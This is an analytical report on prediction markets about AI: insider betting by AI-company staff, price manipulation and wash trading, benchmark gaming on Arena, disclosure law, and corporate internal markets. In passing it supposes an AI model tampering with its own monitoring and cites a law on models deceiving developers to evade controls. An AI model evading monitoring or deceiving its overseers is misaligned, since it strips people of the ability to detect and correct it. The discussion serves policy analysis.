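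A contract on the release of a major AI model is more plausibly a swap than one on search rankings, because a release can affect share prices and customers' spending. A contract on a safety incident might also qualify if the incident was expensive. The wire fraud charge doesn't depend on the definition of a swap, but it requires a scheme to obtain money or property, which is presumably why Spagnuolo's lawyers also argue that the search data had no commercial value to Google. That argument would be difficult to make about an AI company's launch plans or test results.

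Polymarket has a regulated US exchange and a larger international one. On the international exchange, people can trade anonymously in cryptocurrency with almost no regulation, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). Spagnuolo's lawyers say the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. If the court agrees, American law may not apply to, for example, a British employee of Google DeepMind in London who bets on Gemini's release date.

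Regulators have become more active, at least in speeches and rulemaking. The CFTC's new enforcement director, David Miller, focused his first public speech on insider trading, according to Munis (2026) in *New top federal enforcer has his sights set on ending insider trading*. In October 2026 the agency proposed rules to confirm what it regards as its exclusive jurisdiction over event contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. In November it also finalised a rule that makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting from 29 January 2027, as Tupikova explained in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). That should make it easier to match a suspicious trade to an employee, but not on an anonymous platform abroad. NPR nevertheless found in October that the CFTC had done little policing and left most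 of it to the exchanges. Congress was threatening a crackdown by May, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

The exchanges now forbid insider trading. Polymarket rewrote its rules to exclude anyone who might have confidential information about a contract or could influence its outcome. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. It checks suspicious bettors against social media and employment records, and blocks salaried campaign staff from election markets by matching their names against federal campaign data. At least one campaign worker told NPR they had evaded the block. AI companies don't have to publish lists of their staff, so an exchange would have more trouble screening their employees. An employee can also have a friend or relative place the bet.

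OpenAI's policy bars employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Google called its engineer's alleged conduct a serious breach of its rules and told the Associated Press that the tool involved was available to all employees. Limiting trades only by senior executives, as companies often do for their own shares, would therefore not have covered this case.

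### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to defend insiders openly. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". The legal scholar Henry Manne made a similar case for stock markets in 1966. If a price is meant to forecast an event, excluding the people who know most about it seems perverse. A ban also leaves some insider trading in place, which favours insiders who are willing to break the rules and makes it harder for everyone else to judge how much a price reflects inside knowledge.

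The case for letting insiders bet is weaker when the information would soon have come out without them. Bets from 13 wallets on OpenAI's browser gave other traders at most 40 hours' notice of its launch. A competitor might pay for that notice, but the public gains almost nothing. An early warning about a dangerous model would be worth far more, so safety is the best argument for allowing these bets, though none of the known ones has given such a warning.

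The usual objection to insider betting is that outsiders lose money. Defenders can reply that nobody has to trade, and that a market could warn people that insiders are welcome. Suspicion of insider trading has not driven everyone away from markets on AI launches, which still drew millions of dollars in late 2025, more than two years after the earliest trades that Unusual Whales flagged. But people bet on launches partly for fun. A market on the results of a safety test has fewer such bettors to absorb the losses, so the spiral in Glosten and Milgrom's model is a more serious threat there. A government or charity that wanted the information could cover the losses itself by offering to trade at fair-looking prices. It would then be paying employees to breach confidentiality, which might be hard to defend in public.

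Employees who bet on what they know can leak company secrets, and a careful company will respond by telling fewer employees. Test results that now go to a whole safety team might go to only three managers, so the people best placed to notice a mistake would no longer see them. Open internal discussion of risks probably does more for safety than a slightly more accurate public market price. Employers can get some of the benefit of a prediction market without the leak by running one for their own staff.

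Betting also gives insiders a reason to keep quiet for longer. They profit from the gap between the current price and the truth, so an employee who plans to bet will want to buy before speaking, if they speak at all. Insiders who can influence the event have an even worse incentive, because they can profit by bringing about the outcome they bet on.

A final objection is that some facts are dangerous to reveal. An exchange can decline to list a contract on how to make a pathogen, but even a harmless-looking price can expose something that a company or government has good reason to keep secret. Outside AI, for example, a sharp rise in the price of the Maduro contract just before the military raid could have warned the target. It could have exposed the raid's existence and timing, which were the most important secrets, without revealing any details of the plan.

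### A launch date, a hacking test and a hidden incident

A launch date is the easiest case. Many employees know it, outsiders like to bet on it, and the contract settles within days or weeks. Insiders will probably make the price more accurate in the last few days, and their bets mainly hurt other bettors and a company that wanted the launch to be a surprise. A reader who sees the price jump from 30 to 80 cents overnight can reasonably suspect a leak. A price several months ahead is less reliable, because employees may not know the date yet.

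An unreleased model's hacking ability is harder to infer from a market price because, as with OpenAI's risk ratings, the price combines the probability that the model has reached the company's highest cyber risk level with the probability that, if it has, the company will report it by the deadline. If outsiders put these at 60% and 50%, the contract should cost 30 cents. Suppose a tester then sees results showing that the model has clearly reached that level.

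- If the tester has no idea what managers will do, the contract is worth 50 cents to them. They buy, and the price rises.
- If the tester also knows that managers will hold the announcement until after the deadline, the contract is worth almost nothing. They bet on No, and the price falls.

The model is equally dangerous in both cases. Insiders' trades make the price a better forecast of how the contract will settle, but on questions like this one, a better forecast can suggest the opposite of the truth about the risk. A regulator who was reassured by the falling price would be seriously mistaken, and more so if the traders were better informed.

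A rising price could alert thieves that a particular company has a model worth stealing before the company has finished securing it. This harm is easy to exaggerate, since a capable foreign intelligence agency presumably already assumes that the leading companies have strong unreleased models. Software makers would learn from the price that they should worry, but not which flaws to fix. The company could instead warn them privately and in detail, which would help them far more than a price and help attackers less.

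Employees who know about an undisclosed safety incident are more likely to stay out of the market than to bet on it. Suppose a company's model tampered with its own monitoring and only ten employees know. A public market might have open offers for 5,000 Yes contracts at an average of 10 cents. An employee who bought them all would spend $500 and make a profit of $4,500 if the incident became public before the contract expired. That is a small reward for risking a well-paid job and possibly prosecution, particularly when investigators would have only ten people to question, whereas everyone at Google had access to its search data.

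Without an insider willing to trade, the price would stay at 10 cents whether or not the incident had happened, so a flat price is only weak evidence that it hadn't. If the price rose, an outsider could not tell whether the cause was a real incident, a rumour or a wealthy trader betting on a theory.

### Lawful ways to get the information out

Required disclosure can give the facts to the people who need them without making everything public. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The largest developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic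 risk from models they use internally. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials can learn of a dangerous weakness before attackers do.

For the hacking test and the hidden incident, this is better than a market price in almost every way. An official receives a description of what happened and can ask questions about it. Nobody has to lose a bet, and the company can't escape the obligation by waiting for a contract to expire.

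The reporting duty has gaps, however. It applies mostly to incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a near miss may fall outside the definition. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Companies write their own summaries, and a company willing to hide an incident from the public may also hide it from the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

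Whistleblowing is the remedy for that. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team has less protection and must rely mainly on general whistleblower law, which is better suited to reports of lawbreaking than of danger, and many of the most worrying decisions at an AI company may be legal.

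A whistleblower also has to come forward with evidence, while a trader can get paid and stay anonymous. Governments could narrow that gap by paying whistleblowers. US financial regulators already pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in large cases. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, far more than the $4,500 in the example above, and the employee would be paid for documents an investigator could check. Rewards can also attract false or exaggerated reports, but an investigator can reject those before they do much damage, while a misleading trade affects the price immediately.

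Regulators could still watch market prices for hints. A sudden cluster of bets on a safety contract would be a good reason to ask the company what had happened, but regulators should not treat a lack of bets as evidence that nothing is wrong.

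## How can market prices and their outcomes be manipulated?

A sudden cluster of bets on an AI safety contract may come from someone who has no inside information and wants to mislead the people watching the price. Someone with power over the event can also change the outcome, and someone with influence over the settlement can change how the exchange records it.

### The cost of pushing a price

The cost is easiest to work out on a market where a computer program takes the other side of every trade. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) sets out a widely studied design of this kind, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). A sponsor funds the program, which always offers to trade, so traders don't have to wait for someone who disagrees with them.

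Let y and n be the numbers of Yes and No contracts that traders hold. The program uses the cost function

C(y, n) = b log(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of Yes is

π = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The sponsor chooses the liquidity parameter, b, and doubling it doubles the money needed to move the price by a given amount. The total charge depends only on where the price starts and ends, as *LOPMM* (2026) explains, so a manipulator can't save money by splitting up the order.

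Suppose b is $1,000 and a manipulator wants to raise the price of Yes from 10 cents to 50 cents. The odds π/(1 − π) equal e^((y − n)/b), so raising them from 1/9 to 1 takes 1,000 × log 9 ≈ 2,197 Yes contracts, which cost 1,000 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ $588. If the true chance of the event is 10%, the contracts are worth about $220, so the manipulator expects to lose about $368.

Making a risk look smaller is cheaper than making it look larger. A company that wants its model to seem safe could push the same price from 10 cents down to 2 cents by buying 1,695 No contracts for $1,609. It would lose the whole sum if the event happened and make $85 if it didn't. If the original 10-cent price was accurate, the company would have a 90% chance of making a profit and an expected loss of only $84.

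The possible gains are much larger. Suppose a regulator is considering a delay that would cost the company $50 million. If the lower price has even a 1% chance of persuading the regulator not to impose the delay, that chance is worth $500,000 to the company. Other traders may push the price back up, but the company could push it down again three times a day for a month at an expected cost of about $7,600.

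A sponsor can make such attacks more expensive by raising b, but this puts more of its own money at risk. By a formula in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), the sponsor of a two-outcome market that opens at 50 cents can lose at most b log 2, or $693 if b is $1,000. For an attacker to face an expected cost of $500,000 for a single push from 10 cents to 2 cents, b would have to be about $5.9 million, and the sponsor could lose up to $4.1 million.

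Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with one another instead of using the LMSR, so the cost of moving a price there depends on how many offers are open near the current price. That cost may be very low for a contract that attracts little trading.

### Will other traders push the price back?

The usual defence of prediction markets is that a manipulator's expected loss is another trader's expected profit. In the LMSR example, the manipulator expects to lose $368, and a trader who knows the true chance is 10% expects to make the same amount by returning the price from 50 cents to 10 cents.

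Hanson goes further in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, arguing that manipulators should make prices more accurate. A manipulator's purchase raises the price if other traders think it might reflect real information. But traders who expect manipulators have more reason to do research and bet against them. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) works this out in a version of Kyle's model of informed trading, where the manipulator wants the price to be near a target that other traders don't know exactly. The target's average value doesn't affect prices, because the other traders allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can improve accuracy on average by making it more profitable to be informed.

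This argument works only if informed people can trade and find it worthwhile. If the facts are inside an AI company, the people best able to correct the price are usually forbidden to bet. A long wait for settlement also weakens the correction. Suppose a contract settles in five years, the exchange pays no interest and a bank pays 4%. A trader who knows that the true chance is 10% does better buying No than leaving the money in the bank only while Yes costs more than about 26 cents. If someone pushed the price of Yes to 50 cents, such traders would push it back only to about 26 cents, which is still 16 points too high.

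Manipulators mostly failed in early laboratory experiments, several of which are reviewed in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011). In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter had participants trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to identify the payout. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The others allowed for the upward pressure, and the manipulation had no effect. However, they knew which direction the manipulators wanted to move the price, and traders outside a laboratory won't always know that.

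In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could see the prices but not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Manipulators earned more if more observers guessed a particular value. They tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than without them.

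Deck and colleagues thought the earlier manipulators had been too weak because they bore their own trading losses. Their experiment used similar clues and eight ordinary traders, each with 300 units of experimental money per round. In 16 of the 20 rounds of the manipulation session, they added one manipulator who knew the right answer, bore no trading losses, and earned money only when observers invested in a wrong answer.

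These manipulators could stop prices from conveying the traders' information and could mislead the observers. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version and designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, so it shows that manipulation can work, but not how often it would. But a company with $50 million at stake would resemble these manipulators more than those in the earlier studies, because trading losses would matter little to it.

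Even an unsuccessful manipulator can do harm. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which decision-makers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation led them to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. A company that can't move an AI risk price might therefore still benefit from convincing regulators that someone else has manipulated it.

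### Experiments on real markets

Racetrack bettors seem to correct prices quickly. In 1998 the economist Colin Camerer reported placing large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelling them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But horse races are frequent and similar, so regular bettors probably know roughly what the odds should be.

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) studied large uninformed trades on three election betting markets: Wall Street betting from 1880 to 1944, the Iowa Electronic Market from 1988, and TradeSports from 2001. They also made 15 bets on two related Iowa markets for the 2000 presidential election. In a later version, they concluded that almost every attempt at manipulation moved prices at first, but prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

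It is hard to tell from historical attacks where the price would have gone without the attack, and 15 bets are too few to detect a small lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved both problems with an experiment on 817 Manifold markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to push each price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone.

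In one experiment, researchers pushed prices up in some prediction markets and down in others. Many of the markets were about AI. The gap between the two groups began at 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, when the researchers last measured it. Traders had therefore undone less than half of the manipulation after two months.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move by 5 points, a sum users could convert into only $2 of charitable donations. But play money doesn't seem to explain the result. When Manifold briefly offered contracts in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them, spending an average of $15.72 per market to move the price by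 4 points. Part of the effect again remained six days later, the last day for which they had data on the full sample.

Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. If you have no strong opinion about an event and see its price rise from 30% to 35%, you may assume that someone knows something you don't. In their simulations, traders who ignored the price reversed part of the manipulated price change, while traders who adopted the price as their own belief reversed none of it.

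This is worrying for AI risk, because few traders can estimate the chance of an unusual AI accident without looking at what others think. The experiment may understate the problem, since a real manipulator can trade in the same market repeatedly. Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded questions that would settle after 2025, which they thought might be easier to manipulate. On the other hand, they moved prices by amounts small enough to look plausible. A jump from 10% to 50% might attract more suspicion and be corrected faster.

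### Fake trading volume

Traders can fake heavy trading with wash trades, which don't really change anyone's position. For example, a trader can sell contracts from one of their accounts to another. This can mislead people, who often take heavy trading as a sign that a price reflects the views of a large crowd.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for this in Polymarket's public trading records. The study first appeared in November 2025. They gave each account a starting score based on how consistently it closed its positions instead of holding them until settlement. They then repeatedly averaged that score with the scores of the accounts it traded with:

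new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners).

Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. A legitimate professional trader may also close every position but trades mostly with ordinary customers. If those customers' scores average 0.2, the professional's score falls to 0.6. Sirolly and colleagues counted trades between accounts with high enough scores as probable wash trades.

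They flagged nearly a quarter of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025. The weekly share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose back to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the flagged share was 45% of volume in sports, 17% in elections, 12% in politics and 3% in cryptocurrency. They gave no separate figure for AI.

Most of these traders probably weren't trying to influence forecasts. Polymarket didn't verify users' identities or charge trading fees at the time, and many users expected it to reward active traders with a new cryptocurrency. But fake volume can help a manipulator. By default, Polymarket's home page ranked markets by their volume over the previous 24 hours, so someone could push a price and then use wash trades to make the market look important and busy. Yash Kanoria, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2025)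 that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information.

The exact amount is uncertain because nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check the method against. When *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same method to a different set of Polymarket markets, it flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded. A narrower test in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median share of 0.97% across 600 markets. That test counts only accounts trading with themselves or immediately reversing a trade, so it would miss a large group of accounts working together. All three figures depend heavily on the method and the markets included, but reported volume is a poor guide to the number of people whose trades produced a Polymarket price.

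### When an AI company controls the outcome

An AI company has much more control over the outcomes of many of these contracts than a sports team has over a match. It can move a launch from 30 June to 1 July for an ordinary business reason, and nobody outside could tell whether a bet had influenced the decision. The winnings would rarely matter to the company, but they might matter to an employee who can delay a release. An employee who had bought 20,000 No contracts at 30 cents each on a launch by 30 June would make $14,000 from that one-day delay.

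A company can also choose how to test its model. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on a benchmark should score about 50% with one attempt per problem, but about 75% with two independent attempts if a problem counts as solved when either succeeds. Both results are legitimate if the company describes them properly, but a contract on whether the model will reach 70% could settle either way unless its rules specify the number of attempts. Similar choices include how long the model may work on a problem and which software tools it can use.

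A company can also profit from pushing the price if it decides not to publish a result. In the LMSR example, a company that lowered the price from 10 to 2 cents expected to lose $84, because the contract had a 10% chance of settling as Yes. If the contract depends on the company's own report and the company has decided not to publish one, the contract will settle as No and the company is certain to make $85.

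Companies have strong reasons not to hide a dangerous result just to win a bet. Exchanges forbid people who can influence an outcome from betting on it, and the company could lose much more than its stake if a whistleblower exposed it. A company is more likely to hide such a result to protect its reputation.

### Influencing how a question settles

A contract can also settle wrongly, or on a misleading measurement, even if nobody has changed the underlying event. Several AI contracts settle on Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating strong models.

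*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Some of Singh's colleagues had a stake in the result because they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and also tested the effect of private versions directly.

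In that test, Cohere submitted two copies of the same model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was entirely due to chance, and a company that can hide the lower score benefits from it. The scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points above its true level on average. That advantage should shrink as users cast new votes, so contracts that settle soon after a launch are the most exposed.

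Companies normally test versions that differ, which gives them a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Companies can also train on data from Arena. In one of the study's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tests were small, so a rise in a model's Arena ranking may be weak evidence that its general ability has improved, and even weaker evidence that it has become more dangerous.

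The top place on Arena's leaderboard can change within days. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model regained it on the 21st. A contract settling on the 20th could have had a different winner from one settling a day later, although neither company had become much better at AI. Singh and colleagues suspect that the companies could replace each other this fast only because they were testing several versions at once. Arena also did not guarantee that the model on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

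People can also influence a settlement by voting on it. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, whose votes count in proportion to their holdings. In March 2025, they settled about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They voted Yes, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification of the rules but refused refunds. Users accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through several accounts.

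A Yes vote was not necessarily dishonest, because news outlets had reported in February that Ukraine had accepted the terms. But that ambiguity makes a vote worth influencing. If a contract depended on whether an AI company had built artificial general intelligence, or whether AI had caused a particular disaster, there would be plausible arguments on both sides. A voter who also held contracts could vote for the more profitable side.

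### The most exposed questions and the best-supported safeguards

AI outcomes are easiest to manipulate when they depend on a company's own announcement, such as a report of a dangerous capability, or on a narrow lead in a ranking that companies can influence. The number of deaths in an AI accident is much harder to fake, but a trader can move the price of a contract on a rare accident with little money, and few other traders know enough to correct it.

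The best evidence on protecting prices comes from Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment. After a week, traders had reversed 47% of the manipulation in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others. They had reversed 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in those with fewer. Neither difference is conclusive, and the experiment didn't randomly assign these features, so something else about the markets may explain the differences. Still, publishing an independent forecast beside an AI risk price is an easy precaution. It also gives a regulator a reason to investigate before acting on either number if the two suddenly diverge.

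Deck and colleagues found that their manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while open offers to buy and sell remained informative. A regulator could therefore look at those offers as well as the latest price. This idea is promising but has little evidence behind it, and a manipulator who knew about it could start placing misleading offers.

The most important way to protect outcomes is to keep the company from choosing which result counts. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Their experiments show why hiding scores is a problem, but not how well these rules would work. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the AI companies run tests with questions kept secret or replaced every month. This makes it harder for a company to train on the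 answers, although the company could still give testers a different model from the one it releases. A contract should therefore name the exact model, the tester, the number of attempts and the date, and say what happens if no result appears.

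## What did companies learn from prediction markets among their own staff?

A company can run a prediction market that only its employees can access. They can trade without breaching confidentiality, and competitors can't see the prices. An AI company might use one to draw on what its staff know about unreleased models without publishing any of it. Companies have tried such markets since the 1990s, so there is a record of how accurate they were and why most didn't last.

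### How a company sets one up

Google's first market, which opened in April 2005, is the best documented. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) describes how it worked. Any employee could join. Every quarter, each trader received the same amount of play money, called Goobles, and could bet on 25 to 30 new questions, such as how many users Gmail would have by the end of the quarter. Each question had two to five answers, and each answer had a contract that paid one Gooble if it was correct. At the end of the quarter, Google converted the Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader.

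The raffle was a sensible choice because each extra Gooble adds about the same chance of winning, so traders do best by betting on what they believe. If only the top trader won a prize, people would have a reason to bet on long shots, since second place would win nothing.

Many of the questions were about whether Google would meet its quarterly goals, and the prices appeared on the home page of its internal website. About a third of the questions were for fun, such as one on the quality of a new *Star Wars* film. Trading in the fun and serious markets rose and fell together, so the fun markets probably didn't draw people away from the serious ones.

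Other companies made different choices. The table covers the periods that researchers studied.

| Company | Period | Who could trade | Active traders | Questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard | 1996–99 | Invited staff, mostly in marketing and finance | 7 to 26 per question | 12 | Cash, from a stake the company provided |
| Google | 2005–07 | All employees | 1,465 | 270 | Raffle |
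| Ford | 2010 | Marketing, engineering and vehicle design staff | 902 | 149 | Lottery for $100 gift cards |
| Koch Industries | 2008–13 | 58 hand-picked staff | 57 | 1,345 | Recognition for the best traders |

The figures for the last three companies come from *Corporate Prediction Markets*, a draft by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013). The published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) calls Koch only "Firm X".

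Google and Hewlett-Packard matched traders with one another. Ford and Koch used the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which a computer program is always available to trade. This helps when a market has few traders, and it may also improve accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared the two designs in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, and the scoring-rule market was more accurate.

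### Were they more accurate than the company's own forecasts?

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes markets at Hewlett-Packard, most of which had employees forecast a product's monthly sales three months ahead. Chen and Plott divided the possible sales figures into eight to ten ranges and created a contract for each that paid $1 if sales fell within it. Trading lasted a week and took place only at lunchtime and outside working hours. Each market also included about five people from the company's research laboratory who knew little about the product, to give the others more people to trade with.

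Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the 12 questions, and the market was more accurate on six of them. Its average error was only slightly smaller, at 20% compared with 22% for the official forecasts. For one product, the official forecast was 1,838 units and the market's was 1,794, but actual sales were 1,152. The market did better at showing the direction of the error, as its prices correctly indicated in all eight cases whether sales would be above or below the official forecast.

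Managers also used the official forecast to set quotas and pay, so it was not purely a prediction. Chen and Plott heard that staff had sometimes used the market's prices when preparing it, which would have made the official and market forecasts more alike.

Ford used an internal market to forecast weekly sales of six models over 13 weeks. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the market's mean squared error, a measure like the Brier score but for forecasts of any number, was 26% lower than that of Ford's professional forecasters. Its typical error was therefore about 14% smaller. Few traders could see the official forecasts, so traders weren't simply copying them. But the comparison covered only 78 forecasts, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

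The markets' mean squared error was 27% lower than the experts' at Google and 8% to 9% lower at Koch, and neither result is likely to be due to luck. However, organisers had asked the experts only to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges or to name a midpoint, not to make formal forecasts, and the experts may not have tried very hard. Traders could also see those ranges before betting, so they started with the experts' opinion and only had to improve on it.

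Ford also did badly with a market on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Features with mixed support among employees apparently never won over enough of the focus groups, though traders had often given them a reasonable chance. The results cover only the first 15 days, after which Ford began settling these contracts on the market's own final price, the arrangement that can produce a bubble unrelated to the truth.

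### Optimism about the employer

Google's traders were too optimistic about Google. When a question had two possible answers, the one that was better for the company traded at an average of 46% but came true only about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. The bias was largest on questions about whether projects would finish on schedule. There was little sign of it on questions about demand for Google's products, and it didn't affect questions about events outside the company.

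Employees may have bet on their own projects to impress their managers. People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study and tended to take the optimistic side. Mood also contributed to the optimism. After a day when Google's share price rose by 2%, the optimistic bias was about 4 percentage points larger, and the effect disappeared a day later. A wish to impress managers doesn't easily explain such a close link to the share price. New employees were especially optimistic, perhaps because most had come straight from university and took the company's targets for forecasts.

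By the end of the two and a half years, the bias had almost disappeared. Experienced traders and those with good records bet against it and made money, while unsuccessful traders tended to stop trading. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were also less optimistic and more profitable than other traders. A new employee market may therefore need a year or two of settled questions before people can put much trust in its prices.

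Koch's market showed almost no bias from the start. One reason may be that its traders were hand-picked and made an average of 220 trades each. Another may be that they bet on the economy, commodity prices and politics, which they couldn't influence and had less reason to be proud of.

### Information spreads between desks

Cowgill and colleagues used Google's records of where everyone sat to study how opinions spread. A trader was 12% to 20% more likely to take one side of a bet if a colleague ten feet away had already taken it. People on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities. Working relationships had a smaller effect than sitting close together, and friendship had little effect.

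Talking to neighbours seems to have changed Google employees' minds. Employees moved desks about every 90 days, and their trades resembled those of their current and recent neighbours, but not those of people they would sit beside three months later. If Google had been seating like-minded people together, trades would probably have resembled those of future neighbours too. Many of the questions had little to do with the traders' main jobs, though, and knowledge about their own projects may spread differently.

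When traders influence one another, their number exaggerates how much independent information the price contains. Suppose an organiser averages n forecasts, all equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ. The average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 50 employees and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. A safety team that sits together and discusses every test result could easily be more correlated than that.

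### The intelligence agencies' market

US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network, where thousands of participants, including several hundred regulars, traded for points. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tested the market against the agencies' official judgements in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, by posting 99 predictions from 41 intelligence reports as questions on the market.

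The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. On average, the market's forecasts were 30 percentage points from the outcome (counted as 0% or 100%), and the estimates from the reports were 42 points away. Traders could use news published after the reports, but that probably doesn't explain the market's lead, because the lead was no larger when more time had passed since the report.

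A bigger problem is that the readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their estimates differed by at least 50 points. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, also found that the forecasts readers wrote down before reading each report were strongly correlated with what they then said the report implied.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
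|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers did about as well on their own as the whole market. They did somewhat better after reading the reports, although their lead over the market could be due to chance. Stastny and Lehner's study is therefore weak evidence for replacing analysts with a market, but better evidence for asking analysts to state probabilities.

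The market was also poorly calibrated. It gave 15 events a 60% to 80% chance, and only 4 of them happened. The reports overestimated the chances of events by even more. Stastny and Lehner suspect that these questions were unusually hard.

### Why most markets closed or stayed small

In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) reviewed companies' internal prediction markets for Upstart, an AI lending company that was considering one. More than two dozen large organisations had tried them, including Microsoft, Intel and Goldman Sachs, but most trials were short. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that these markets fail to catch on than about why. They advised Upstart against an internal market except for limited uses. They sell forecasting services that compete with such markets, but the many abandoned trials support their advice.

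One reason companies' internal prediction markets end is that they often depend on a few enthusiasts. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended with the research partnership that created it, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates left.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects later became a well-known failure. The managers may not have wanted a struggling project measured too precisely, or they may have already known about the problems and wanted to keep them from the rest of the staff.

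Managers don't always react this way. Google failed to hire a senior executive for a new project six quarters in a row, and traders had correctly bet against the hire. An executive said at a company meeting that they were "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then explained how the plan had changed. Google made the hire that quarter. But nobody knows how often a market leads to a better decision. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to find out by randomly choosing which of Google's goals would have a market, but there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

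Good questions are also hard to find, because the staff must know something useful, managers must be undecided about what to do, and the outcome must be clear enough to settle. Yagudin and colleagues estimate that employees' time on Google's first market cost around $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. A manager might not notice the benefit even if decisions improved.

A company's most important questions may be too sensitive to ask its staff. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, explained that if a few people know about a possible acquisition, anyone who sees a market price for it also becomes an insider, which has legal consequences for trading the company's shares. Google ran markets on more than 60% of its quarterly goals but left out those that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

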